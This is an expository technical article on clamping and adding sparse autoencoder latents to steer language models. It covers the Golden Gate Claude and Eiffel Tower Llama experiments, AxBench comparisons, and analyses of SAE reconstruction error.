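# Clamping sparse autoencoder features when reconstruction error and feature absorption are present

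## What clamping a latent does to a model's activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger network, usually a language model. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each unit of the dictionary is called a latent, or in many papers a "feature". Some latents are active mainly on text about one recognisable thing, such as a bridge or a bug in a program. Researchers clamp a latent by fixing its activation at a chosen value while the model runs, and then look at what the model writes. They do this to test whether the latent has the effect its label suggests, and also to steer models, which means changing their behaviour by editing activations instead of retraining.

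An SAE's reconstruction error and the way it divides concepts among latents both limit how much we can learn from clamping a latent.

### The residual stream and the autoencoder

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them through a stack of layers. For each token it maintains a vector, the residual stream. According to *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), this vector encodes everything the model has computed about the token up to that layer. A layer does not overwrite the stream. It adds to it, and *CircuitSteer* (2026) gives the update as

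$$h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(h_l),$$

where $h_l$ is the stream at layer $l$ and $F_l$ stands for that layer's attention and feed-forward computations. So a vector that an experimenter adds at one layer stays in the sum at every later layer, together with whatever those layers compute from it.

The single coordinates of the stream mean little. The working assumption in this field is that a model represents concepts as directions, and that it fits in more concepts than the vector has dimensions by using directions that are nearly, but not exactly, at right angles. Researchers call the second part of this assumption superposition. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, started from it when they trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. Their SAE has two steps. For an activation $x$ and a dictionary of $F$ latents, the encoder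 computes how active each latent is, and the decoder adds up the corresponding directions:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so a latent is either silent or positive. The vector $w_i$ determines when latent $i$ becomes active. The vector $d_i$ is its decoder direction, which the latent contributes to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ in proportion to its activation. Training adjusts all the weights and biases to minimise the loss

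$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\, \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|d_i\| \,\Big].$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with each latent's activation, so training favours reconstructions that use few latents. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of sparsity relative to reconstruction. The penalty includes the length $\|d_i\|$ because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making $f_i$ smaller and $d_i$ longer in proportion, without changing the reconstruction.

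Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the residual stream at the model's middle layer. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, so up to 35% could be missing from the reconstructions.

The penalty also causes shrinkage. It grows with the size of the activations, so the SAE systematically underestimates how active its latents should be. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) surveys the main newer designs, which enforce sparsity by other means. Top-k SAEs keep only the $k$ largest activations on each token. Batch Top-k SAEs keep an average of $k$ per token across each training batch, so some tokens get more latents than others. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent and pass activations above it at full size. Gated SAEs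 compute whether a latent is active separately from how strongly it activates. All of these designs change the encoder, but the decoder remains a weighted sum of directions, and the effect of a clamp depends only on that sum.

### The arithmetic of a clamp

Call the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild the error term, $e(x) = x - \hat{x}$. Then

$$x = \hat{x} + e(x)$$

holds exactly for any SAE, good or bad, because the error is by definition whatever is missing. The clamping procedure of Templeton and colleagues starts from this split. They compute the reconstruction, replace the activation of one latent $i$ with a fixed number $c$, leave the error term unchanged, and run the later layers on the new sum. They do so for every input and at every token position. The number $c$ may even be negative, which the encoder itself could never produce; the edit then simply adds a negative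 multiple of $d_i$.

Written out, the edited activation is

$$x' = \underbrace{b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j(x)\, d_j + c\, d_i}_{\text{edited reconstruction}} \;+\; \underbrace{x - b_{\text{dec}} - \sum_{j} f_j(x)\, d_j}_{\text{error, unchanged}} .$$

The bias appears once with a plus and once with a minus. So does every latent other than $i$. What remains is

$$x' = x + \big(c - f_i(x)\big)\, d_i .$$

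As an example of this cancellation, suppose an SAE without a bias encodes the activation vector $x = (4, 3)$ with two latents. The first has direction $(1, 0)$ and activation 3, and the second has direction $(0, 1)$ and activation 2. The reconstruction is $(3, 2)$, so the error is $(1, 1)$. Clamping the first latent to 10 changes the reconstruction to $(10, 2)$, and adding the error back gives $(11, 3)$. This equals the original vector plus $10 - 3 = 7$ times the first latent's direction.

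The SAE therefore contributes only the direction of the edit, $d_i$, and, through $f_i(x)$, its size. The other latents could be meaningless, and the reconstruction could miss nearly everything, without changing $x'$. A poor SAE thus does no extra damage to the activation when an experimenter keeps the error, but a successful clamp is also no evidence that the SAE describes the rest of the activation well.

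Because of shrinkage, ablating a latent can leave part of its feature in the activations. Suppose a latent's activation should be 4 but the encoder gives 3. Ablation, which clamps the latent to zero, removes only $3\,d_i$. The remaining $d_i$ is in the error term, which the edit adds back.

If the encoder is run again on the edited vector $x'$, it may not return $c$ for latent $i$, because the clamp only sets a coefficient in the decoder's sum. The edit changes the pre-ReLU input to each latent $j$ by $(c - f_i)\, w_j \cdot d_i$, so latents that were inactive on $x$ may also become active.

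### Clamping and adding a constant

Instead of clamping the latent, many studies add a fixed multiple of its decoder direction to the residual stream, $x' = x + \alpha d_i$. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) uses this method to study sycophancy in language models. *SAIF* (2025), which steers how models follow instructions, adds the scaled direction to the SAE's output instead of the full activation, so it leaves out the reconstruction error that the first method keeps.

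With the error kept, the only difference between the two methods is the term $f_i(x)$. Where the latent is silent, $f_i(x) = 0$, and clamping to $c$ is the same operation as adding $c\,d_i$. Where it is active, they part. With a target of 10 and an added constant of 10:

| Latent's own activation | Push from clamping | Push from adding | Coefficient after clamping | Coefficient after adding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
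| 0 | +10 | +10 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | +6 | +10 | 10 | 14 |
| 12 | −2 | +10 | 10 | 22 |

In the last row, the clamp weakens the concept on the token where the latent was most active. An experimenter who wants to strengthen the concept on every token may not intend this. Adding a constant instead would raise the latent by the same amount on every token and preserve the differences between tokens, which clamping erases. Ablating the latent requires subtracting $f_i(x)$, which varies from token to token, so no single constant works.

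*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for methods of steering Google's Gemma models, directly compares adding with clamping. Like Anthropic's, its clamp adds the reconstruction error back and sets the latent to a steering factor times its maximum activation. A language model rated the outputs for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. Averaged over two models and two layers in each, adding scored 0.165 overall and clamping 0.088. The gap was wider on the 2-billion-parameter model than on the 9-billion-parameter one. A variant that clamps only when the activation is below the target scored 0.090, about the same as the ordinary clamp.

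The main gap in scores is puzzling because a sparse latent is inactive on most tokens, and the algebra implies that the two edits should agree there at equal strength. The formula printed in *AxBench* may explain the gap, because it uses the encoder's linear output as the latent's activation, with no ReLU or threshold. If the code did the same, an inactive latent could have a strongly negative value, and clamping it to a tiny positive target would still change the model's activations a lot. This would also be consistent with the finding that small steering factors affected the models much as large ones did. The scores alone cannot confirm this guess about the code. Even so, they are weak grounds for preferring one method to the other in general.

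### An exact edit and a fat-handed one

The identity $x' = x + (c - f_i)\,d_i$ describes a change to the activation vector. Researchers who clamp a latent usually want to learn about a concept, for example whether the model's representation of a bridge causes it to talk about bridges. Philosophers of causation have terms for this gap between the vector and the concept.

Dong, in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, sets out the conditions that the philosopher James Woodward places on an ideal intervention. To learn the effect of $X$ on $Y$, the intervention must override the usual causes of $X$, must influence $Y$ only through $X$, and must be independent of the other causes of $Y$. An intervention that breaks the second condition is fat-handed. In Woodward's definition, which Gillett, Whyte and colleagues (2022) quote in *Defending the use of the mutual manipulability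 criterion*, it also changes variables that affect $Y$ and are not on the route through $X$. Suppose a doctor tests whether a painkiller relieves headaches by handing out a tablet that also contains caffeine. If the headaches stop, the doctor can't tell whether the painkiller helped, and measuring its dose more precisely would not settle the question.

Clamping a latent is a textbook intervention on its coefficient, because the experimenter's value replaces the one computed from the input. (Adding a constant leaves the coefficient dependent on the input, so it is what Dong calls a soft intervention, which can still be informative.) But later layers receive the whole activation vector, not just this coefficient. If a later component responds to a direction $v$, clamping the coefficient from $f_i$ to $c$ changes that component's input by $(c - f_i)\, v \cdot d_i$, where $d_i$ is the latent's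 decoder direction. When $c \neq f_i$, this change is zero only if $v$ and $d_i$ are orthogonal, and under superposition many pairs of directions are not. For example, if two unit vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.1, adding 50 times one of them to the activations increases the component along the other by 5.

In practice, clamping often changes activations by a large amount. Templeton and colleagues found that interesting results typically required setting a latent outside the range it reaches on ordinary text, and they mostly used values between −10 and 10 times its observed maximum. At around 100 times the maximum, the model tended to break down and might repeat a single token indefinitely. They suspected that values outside the ordinary range were needed because they changed only one latent, while several related latents would normally be active together. If so, a clamp puts the model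 in a state that its own processing would rarely produce, even when the latent matches its label perfectly.

The label may also fail to identify a single cause. Dong's example is total cholesterol, the sum of a component that protects against heart disease (HDL) and one that promotes it (LDL). Two diets can bring patients to the same total with different mixtures and opposite effects on the heart, so total cholesterol has no definite effect, however carefully a trial controls it. A latent that bundles several concepts has a related problem. Clamping it always pushes along the same $d_i$, so the mixture doesn't vary as it does with cholesterol, but it remains unclear which concept produced the behaviour. Dong also notes that an intervention can be well defined for one outcome and ill defined for another. For example, a clamp might be good evidence about whether a model mentions bridges but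 poor evidence about why its arithmetic got worse.

Clamping a latent can change an activation vector exactly as intended and still be a fat-handed intervention on a concept, meaning that it affects other things too. Any clamping experiment therefore has to consider when an exact edit to the vector supports a claim about the concept. One source of trouble is the error term, because part of the concept may sit there, where the clamp can't reach it, and the outcome can depend on whether the experimenter keeps, drops or recomputes that term. The other is feature absorption, in which a specific latent takes over part of a general concept's direction, so the general latent stays inactive on some inputs where the concept is present.

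## Golden Gate Claude and its open-model replication

In the best-known example of clamping, from May 2024, Anthropic's researchers fixed a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge at a high value, and Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. Eighteen months later, in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) tried to repeat the experiment on an open model, using the Eiffel Tower instead of the bridge, and found it much harder than the original had suggested.

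### The bridge latent and its label

Templeton and colleagues studied the version of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model, that customers were using. They chose the middle layer because they expected to find abstract concepts there. The bridge latent comes from the largest of their three dictionaries, which has 34 million latents. About 65% of these never became active in a sample of ten million tokens, so about 12 million were in use.

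The researchers labelled the latent by looking at the passages that activated it. They then had another Anthropic model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about 1,000 activations on a scale from 0 (the label is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (the label identifies the text cleanly). The strongest activations were nearly all on references to the bridge. Weaker ones also occurred on references to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments elsewhere. The latent also activated on images of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text.

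Such grades show that the text is about the bridge when the latent is strongly active, but they don't measure whether the latent is active every time the bridge comes up. Templeton and colleagues had no rigorous way to measure that. As a basic check, they used the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and the bridge latent had the highest average activation of any latent in every language they tried.

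The weak activity on other landmarks may mean that the model represents its confidence by the strength of the activation, that the latent responds a little to related ideas, or that the SAE separated the concepts badly. None of these explanations is enough to determine what a clamp does, because the encoder determines when a latent is active and the clamp uses only the decoder direction.

Measured by the cosine similarity of decoder directions, the bridge latent's neighbours include latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio. Anthropic's announcement of the paper, *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*, also lists Ghirardelli Square, the 1906 earthquake and Hitchcock's San Francisco film *Vertigo*. (San Francisco itself has eleven latents in the largest dictionary.) Pushing activations along the bridge direction therefore also pushes them, by a smaller amount, along the neighbours' directions.

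### What the clamped model wrote

For the main demonstration, the researchers clamped the latent to 10 times its highest observed activation at every token position and left the error term unchanged. Claude normally tells users who ask about its physical form that it has none because it is an AI model. With the latent clamped, it answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described the bridge as its body. According to Anthropic, the model brought up the bridge in reply to almost any query. Clamping a latent for transport infrastructure to 5 times its maximum had a milder effect, making the model mention a bridge where it otherwise would not have.

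The paper came out on 21 May 2024. Two days later Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024) introduced a public version, which stayed online for 24 hours. Asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Willison, in a blog post of 24 May also titled *Golden Gate Claude*, asked it for names for a pet pelican. The first suggestion was "Golden Gate", which the answer described as fitting because of the striking orange colour and beautiful suspension cables. The answer is fluent and does what the user asked, except that it mentions suspension cables when describing a pelican.

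This was a proper test of the label, because the researchers had derived it from text that activates the latent and then tried the clamp on prompts that don't. The effect might not have matched the label. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) argues that a label drawn from a latent's top examples can describe when the latent is active without describing what its direction causes. That study also adds random vectors to the activations as a control. Claude's talk of the Golden Gate Bridge can be attributed to the bridge direction without such a control, since a random vector would be very unlikely to produce the same landmark. A random vector of equal size would be useful for judging the side effects, some of which might come from any disturbance that large.

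Anthropic went further and concluded that the latents are probably a faithful part of how the model represents the world and uses those representations. The clamp is weaker evidence for this claim, because a direction can cause a behaviour even if the model doesn't rely on it in ordinary use. Testing whether Claude relies on the bridge latent would require removing the latent from the model's activations while it processes text about the bridge, then checking whether it can still follow the subject.

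Another latent in the paper, active on errors in computer code, comes closer to such a test. When the researchers clamped it high on correct code, the model invented an error message. When they clamped it to a large negative value on faulty code, the model predicted what the program would have printed without the bug. In the bridge examples, they only raised the latent's activation. Templeton and colleagues write that they lack rigorous methods for evaluating whether their latents faithfully capture the model's computations.

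The clamp also made the model claim to *be* the bridge, although we might expect a latent for references to the bridge only to produce more references to it. A plausible reason is that the researchers clamped the latent at every token position, including those in the question. The edit then affects words such as "your" in "your physical form", and later layers may treat the bridge as the thing the user is asking about. Text about the bridge would rarely put the model in that state.

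Anthropic called the demo "a precise, surgical change" to the model's internal activations, and contrasted it with a system prompt that tells Claude to pretend. That description fits the vector arithmetic, but it makes the change in behaviour sound more precise than it was. In the same announcement, Anthropic warned users about unexpected and even jarring replies.

### Why ten times the maximum

Ten times the maximum activation is far outside the latent's ordinary range. Templeton and colleagues suspected that they needed such high values because they raised one latent without the others that usually activate with it. For the bridge, those might be latents for San Francisco, suspension bridges and tourism, and the extra strength may make up for their absence. The strength needed varied between latents.

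If this guess is right, activating the related latents together should work at more ordinary strengths, and clamping one of them more strongly would make the proportions between them less natural.

*ScopeSAE* (2026) gives the usual explanation for why the model breaks down at much higher values, such as 100 times the maximum. A larger added vector moves the activation further from those that occurred in training, until general damage obscures the specific effect. The paper adds that the useful range is specific to each combination of method and model.

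### Seven comparisons with few-shot vectors

Templeton and colleagues also checked whether they needed an SAE to steer the model. They took seven latents that had steered it successfully and that they could find with one or two positive and negative text examples. For each latent, they used the same examples to build a steering vector without the SAE. They averaged the middle-layer activations at the last token of the positive texts, subtracted the average for the negative texts, and added a hand-tuned multiple of the difference to the model's activations.

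The few-shot vector worked about as well as the latent for gender bias and agreement. In the other five cases (secrecy, sycophancy, code errors, self-improving AI and making methamphetamine), only the latent gave useful results.

The comparison favours the latents, because the researchers included only cases in which the latent had already worked. A vector from one or two examples also captures whatever else those examples have in common. The researchers acknowledged that other methods might do as well or better with more examples, and the benchmark *AxBench* later found that difference vectors did better on Google's Gemma 2 models. It built the same kind of vector from 144 examples per concept, half of them positive, and these vectors averaged 0.239 on its overall scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.165 for SAE latents. So an SAE is most useful for finding directions that nobody thought to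 look for, and may be unnecessary for someone who already has a concept in mind and can collect examples of it.

### The Eiffel Tower Llama

Louapre used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and SAEs that other researchers had published for it. On Neuronpedia, a website for inspecting latents, he found one clear Eiffel Tower latent in layer 15 of 32. It was active on 0.007% of tokens, and its highest recorded activation was 4.77.

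He began by adding multiples of the feature's decoder direction, which has length 1, but no single strength suited two different prompts. On "Who are you?", a strength of 8 made the model present itself as a large metal structure, and 11 produced repetitive gibberish. On a request for business ideas, 8 had no obvious effect and 11 led to a clear mention of the tower.

To choose a strength systematically he borrowed the scoring of *AxBench*. A language model, here GPT-OSS, gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

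$$S = \frac{3}{1/s_{\text{concept}} + 1/s_{\text{instruction}} + 1/s_{\text{fluency}}},$$

which counts as zero if any of them is zero. Louapre tried strengths from 0 to about 14 on 50 prompts. Below 5 the model behaved almost as usual. Between 5 and 10 it began to mention the tower, while its fluency and its attention to the instruction fell abruptly. Above that even the tower disappeared, and the model wrote strings such as "E E E E E". The best strength was 8.5, though the curve was very noisy.

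On 400 fresh prompts, adding at 8.5 scored 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. The overall average was much lower, at 0.44, because more than half of the answers scored zero on at least one criterion. Any answer without a zero gets at least 1 overall, so at most 44% of the answers can have avoided one. The Eiffel Tower model therefore typically produced a mixture of successes and failures rather than consistently moderate answers.

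The best strength for the Eiffel Tower latent was 8.5, less than twice its maximum activation. Anthropic had used 10 times the maximum for its Golden Gate Bridge feature, but Louapre found that even a strength of 20, about 4 times the Eiffel Tower latent's maximum, nearly always produced gibberish. He could not explain the difference, though the lengths of the vectors may help explain it.

In layer 15 of Llama, a typical activation vector has a length of about 15. Adding a vector of length 8.5 at right angles to it turns it by about 30 degrees. A vector at ten times the latent's maximum would have a length of 48, more than three times that of the activation, and would turn it by over 70 degrees. Because Llama rescales the residual stream before each layer's computations, the original content would enter the next computation at about 87% of its usual size after the smaller addition, but at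 only about 30% after the larger one.

Multiples of a latent's maximum are a poor unit for comparing models, because that maximum may be a different share of a typical activation's length in each model. The tower latent's maximum is nearly a third of that length. If the bridge latent's maximum was a much smaller share in Claude, then 10 times that maximum may have been no larger a change, relative to a typical activation, than Louapre's 8.5. This is only a possibility, since Anthropic kept some details of the model confidential. Claude 3 Sonnet may also tolerate larger disturbances than an 8-billion-parameter model does.

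### Clamping against adding

Louapre next replaced adding with clamping, at the same strength of 8.5. The model included the tower more often, and its fluency and instruction scores did not drop. He had tuned the strength for adding and did not retune it for clamping, so any bias in the comparison would favour adding.

*AxBench* had found the opposite on Gemma, where adding scored 0.165 and clamping scored 0.088. These scores are so low that most answers must have scored zero with either method. By the same reasoning as before, the share that scored above zero was at most about one in six with adding and one in eleven with clamping.

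*AxBench* covered 500 concepts at each of two layers in two models, while Louapre studied one hand-picked latent. But *AxBench* used only ten instructions per concept, five to choose among 14 strengths and five to score the choice. Louapre's curve was noisy even with 50 prompts, so five could easily lead to a bad choice of strength. A bad choice would lower the scores of both methods, though, so it does not explain why clamping did worse.

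Researchers also mean different things by a clamp. Templeton and colleagues replace the latent's activation, which is zero when the latent is silent. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) defines clamping without an SAE: it replaces the activation vector's component along the steering direction, which is rarely exactly zero. The formula printed in *AxBench* replaces the encoder's linear output, which can be strongly negative. Here are invented values for one token on which the latent is silent, with a target of 8.5:

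| What the clamp replaces | Value before the edit | Resulting push |
|---|---|---|
| The latent's activation | 0 | 8.5 |
| The component along the direction | 2 | 6.5 |
| The encoder's linear output | −6 | 14.5 |

Adding 8.5 would give a push of 8.5. With the first definition, clamping and adding are the same on nearly every token of ordinary text, because the Eiffel Tower latent is active on only 7 tokens in 100,000. The two differ once the model has started to write about the tower.

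The difference between clamping and adding may matter because a language model generates each token from the text it has already written. *Controlling Speaking Rate in Autoregressive TTS via Activation Steering* (2026) makes this argument for models that generate speech. Adding applies the same push whatever the current activation is, so the pushes build up over a long output and can take the model outside the region it was trained on. A clamp measures the current value first and adds only the difference. Louapre likewise suggested that clamping prevents excessive activations. But this explanation predicts that clamping would mainly improve fluency, whereas it actually increased the presence of the tower in the output.

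That result fits better with his other suggestion, that parts of the model may counteract the added vector and a clamp would restore what they remove. He proposed looking at answers in which the model says it is the Eiffel Tower and then takes it back.

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) used SAE latents to push models off the topic of a question. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes interrupted itself with a remark like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the topic while the steering was still on. It did so explicitly in 3.8% of cases, and smaller models did so less often. The researchers identified 26 latents that seemed to be involved. Ablating them reduced the rate of answers with more than one attempt by 25%, and control tests with random latents suggested that the effect was specific to these 26.

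Something in these models does work against steering, but it doesn't follow that clamping overcomes it. A clamp in layer 15 can compensate only for what happens before the edit, such as attention carrying over information from earlier tokens, and not for resistance in layer 20. Clamping the latent's activation also can't correct for a concept that the model has pushed below zero. The encoder returns zero for an inactive latent however strongly the model is suppressing the concept, so the clamp adds exactly what adding would. Clamping the component along the steering direction would correct for the suppression. Louapre's result would therefore be easier to explain if he used this second type of clamp, but the code printed in his article covers only adding, so it doesn't show which type he used.

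Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, returned to Gemma with better labels. They clamped single latents of the 9-billion-parameter model, kept the error term, and followed Anthropic's procedure at every token. *AxBench* had taken its concepts from Neuronpedia's automatic labels, and acknowledges that these often describe single tokens and miss broader ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched latents to the tags that users put on their posts on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. For example, a latent gets the label "baseball" if it is active on posts with that tag and rarely on others. They kept the best 50 latent-tag pairs and tested each at strengths from 100 to 575.

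For several of the site's forums, clamping now scored about as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that had averaged 0.615 in *AxBench*. Jørgensen and Hansen attribute this to how they selected and labelled the latents. The selected latents steered better than random ones even with their old Neuronpedia labels, which supports this explanation. Jørgensen and Hansen also chose the strength separately for each latent, but this probably does not explain the higher scores. They say *AxBench* used one strength for all latents, whereas *AxBench* describes choosing the best strength separately for each concept.

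This study did not test adding, so it does not establish which method is better. It does show that clamping can work well on Gemma, and that the 0.088 in *AxBench* is not inherent to clamping. A mislabeled latent will score zero for its concept even when clamping it has exactly the effect its direction implies. Judging also introduces errors. Jørgensen and Hansen found that some answers on or close to the right topic received a zero for the concept, and Louapre noticed that his judge sometimes did not count Paris or a large metal structure as a reference to the Eiffel Tower.

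### Several latents, and a plain instruction

Louapre found 19 latents for the Eiffel Tower in seven layers of Llama. He expected that steering several of them together would strengthen the concept and damage the text less. He searched for the best combination of strengths, first for two latents and then for eight, in layers 11 to 23. He used Bayesian optimisation, which chooses the next strengths to try using a statistical model of the results so far. With both sets, fluency and instruction following improved slightly, while the concept score fell slightly. The overall gain over steering a single latent was marginal.

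This result may not count against Anthropic's guess about related latents, which concerned latents with related meanings that are normally active together. Louapre deliberately left out latents for Paris, towers and famous landmarks, and his eight all stood for the Eiffel Tower itself. They were also in different layers. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a push in layer 15 is still present in layer 19, and the second latent may largely have repeated the first, as Louapre suspected. The search may also have missed the best combination, because the scores were so noisy. Nobody has yet tested the guess in this setting by raising the Eiffel Tower latent together with the related latents that are normally active with it.

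The simpler improvements helped more. Louapre lowered the sampling temperature, which makes word choice less random, and penalised tokens the model had already used. This reduced repetition and improved fluency without losing the concept. These settings reduce a side effect of the clamp without changing the latent, so a better score is not evidence that the direction matches the concept more closely.

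Prompting, the simplest method, beat all of these. Louapre gave the unsteered model a system prompt telling it to refer to the Eiffel Tower in every response, and the model scored 1.67 overall, against 0.44 with basic steering. In *AxBench*, prompting averaged 0.894, more than five times the score for SAE latents. Jørgensen and Hansen used better labels and came close to matching prompting, but still fell short. *Mind the Coherence Gap* tested an automatic steering tool from the company Goodfire on two Llama models and also found that prompting was the best method overall.

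Prompting is the obvious way to get a chatbot that talks about the Eiffel Tower. But a prompt relies on the model's learned ability to follow instructions, so its success doesn't show what a particular direction in layer 15 does. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with latents as "controlled" damage to the model, which makes steering less useful in a product. They still see a use for it in research, where a clamp can confirm that a label describes what a latent causes and is not an accident of the texts used to choose it.

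## What the reconstruction error contains: experiments on GPT-2, Gemma and Llama

When Anthropic clamped the bridge latent, it left the error term unchanged. This matters if the error holds part of Claude's representation of the bridge rather than harmless noise.

### How much the SAE leaves out

Researchers usually report the size of the error as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU),

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2},$$

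where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction has an FVU of 0, and an SAE that always returned the average would score 1.

This score can make an SAE look far better than it is. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on ten language models. Those for Qwen-2.5-7B left only 0.04% of the variance unexplained. But about 99.9% of that model's variance lies along a single direction, because a few tokens have enormous values there. These values attract attention from other tokens and can be nearly the same whatever the text is about. The SAEs reconstructed this direction almost perfectly but missed 33% of the variance in all the other directions. Across the models in this comparison, this missed share ranged from 12% to 33%.

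If one direction holds a share $w$ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it exactly, the FVU for the remaining directions is $1/(1-w)$ times the reported FVU. When $w = 0.99$, it is 100 times the reported FVU.

The dominant direction also complicates ablation. An SAE can represent it with one latent that points along it, or with several that point partly along it and cancel out in other directions. Ablating one of these several latents breaks the cancellation and damages the model. In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much ablating them raised the model's prediction loss. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no match in a second SAE trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 latents picked at random. So a large ablation effect may reflect how one training run happened to divide up this direction rather than any concept.

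Other recent figures vary with the layer and the text. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) excludes the extreme tokens and reports that SAEs for several models recover more than 70% of the activations' squared length at every layer, and more than 80% at most layers. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that, on prompts for specific tasks, Google's published SAEs for a 26-layer Gemma model left 6% of the variance unexplained at layer 0 and 53% at layer 22.

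### Reconstruction errors and random vectors

Even a large error would be harmless if the later layers ignored it. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, tested this on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers. He replaced the activations in one layer with their SAE reconstructions. For comparison, he replaced them with random vectors at the same distance from the originals. He measured how far each replacement shifted the model's next-token predictions by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

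$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \log \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)},$$

where $P(t)$ is the probability that the unedited model gives to token $t$, and $Q(t)$ is the probability after the replacement. The divergence is zero if the predictions are identical. If the model gave two words even odds and the replacement shifted them to 90% and 10%, it would be about 0.51.

Across two million tokens, the reconstructions shifted the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vectors did, depending on the layer. Correcting for shrinkage did not remove the gap. Small errors adding up across the text did not explain it either, because the gap remained when Gurnee replaced the activation of just one token. SAEs trained on the outputs of attention layers did better, with reconstructions that shifted the predictions 0.9 to 1.7 times as much as random vectors did. Gurnee concluded that SAEs make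 systematic errors, and that reducing the size of the error might not make reconstructions more faithful.

But random vectors are a weak baseline. GPT-2 small's activations have 768 dimensions, and the dot product of a random unit vector with any given direction is typically about 0.04. If later layers respond to particular directions and filter out small values, a random vector will barely affect them. An error of the same length concentrated in a few of those directions will affect them much more. One commenter on Gurnee's post took the gap as tentative evidence for SAEs, since an SAE with the right directions and slightly wrong activations would produce errors of this kind. In that case nearly every reconstruction should do much worse than a random vector, but Gurnee found that many did about as well and others did very badly.

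In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) found evidence of such filtering. When they rotated a real activation in a random direction, the predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. Ordinary random vectors had much less effect than random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations. Moving an activation towards another real one had an even larger effect.

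Heimersheim later became less confident in that last result. The direction from one activation to another, $x_1 - x$, contains $-x$, so the edit removes some of the original activation as well as adding something new. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, avoided this by using the difference between two unrelated activations, $x_1 - x_2$. With this baseline, most of Gurnee's gap disappeared. The reconstructions and the baseline had nearly the same effect in layer 6, but matched less closely in some other layers.

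The reconstruction error therefore disturbs the predictions about as much as a mixture of real activations does, so it is neither unusually destructive for its size nor harmless noise. This doesn't show that the error is made of meaningful content, because differences between two artificial activations with realistic covariance had almost the same effect as differences between two real ones. Most of the effect may come from moving the activation in directions in which activations usually vary.

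A larger error also doesn't always do more damage to the model's predictions. The SAEs in *ReSAE* (2026) learn only what remains of an activation after a linearly predictable part is removed. They explain less of the variance than ordinary SAEs, but replacing the activations in several layers at once with their reconstructions harms the model's predictions less.

### Predicting the error from the activation

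*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examines what the error contains, using published SAEs for two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 (Gemma Scope) and for Llama 3.1 8B (Llama Scope). The dominant direction matters little here, because leaving it out changes the typical FVU of these SAEs by only a few percent.

They collected about 247,000 activations, fitted linear regressions to 150,000 of them and tested the predictions on the rest. One regression used a fitted matrix $B$ to predict the error vector from the activation, $e(x) \approx Bx$. Its $R^2$, the share of variance explained, was between 15% and 72%, depending on the SAE. Another regression predicted only the squared length of the error, and its $R^2$ was between 70% and 95%.

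Shrinkage alone does not explain why the error can be predicted from the activation. Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% too short. If an SAE only returned every activation 10% too small, the error would be a tenth of the activation and trivial to predict. The predicted error would then point in nearly the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity close to 1, but the researchers found a similarity of around 0.5.

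To explain the results, Engels and colleagues proposed that the error has three parts:

$$e(x) = \underbrace{\sum_{i > m} w_i\, y_i}_{\text{missing concepts}} + \;\mathrm{Dense}(x) + \mathrm{Introduced}(x).$$

The missing concepts are directions $y_i$ that the model uses with strength $w_i$ but that don't fit in a dictionary of $m$ latents. The dense part is anything that doesn't break down into a few directions. The introduced part is the SAE's error on the concepts it does represent.

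Missing concepts would make the length of the error easy to predict. Suppose two missing concepts have perpendicular directions, and each is either absent or present at a fixed strength, 3 for the first and 4 for the second. If both are present, the squared length of their sum is $3^2 + 4^2 = 25$. A linear probe that multiplies the first component by 3 and the second by 4 also gives 25, and it is also correct when only one or neither is present. If the strengths vary and the directions overlap a little, the prediction is no longer exact but can still be good.

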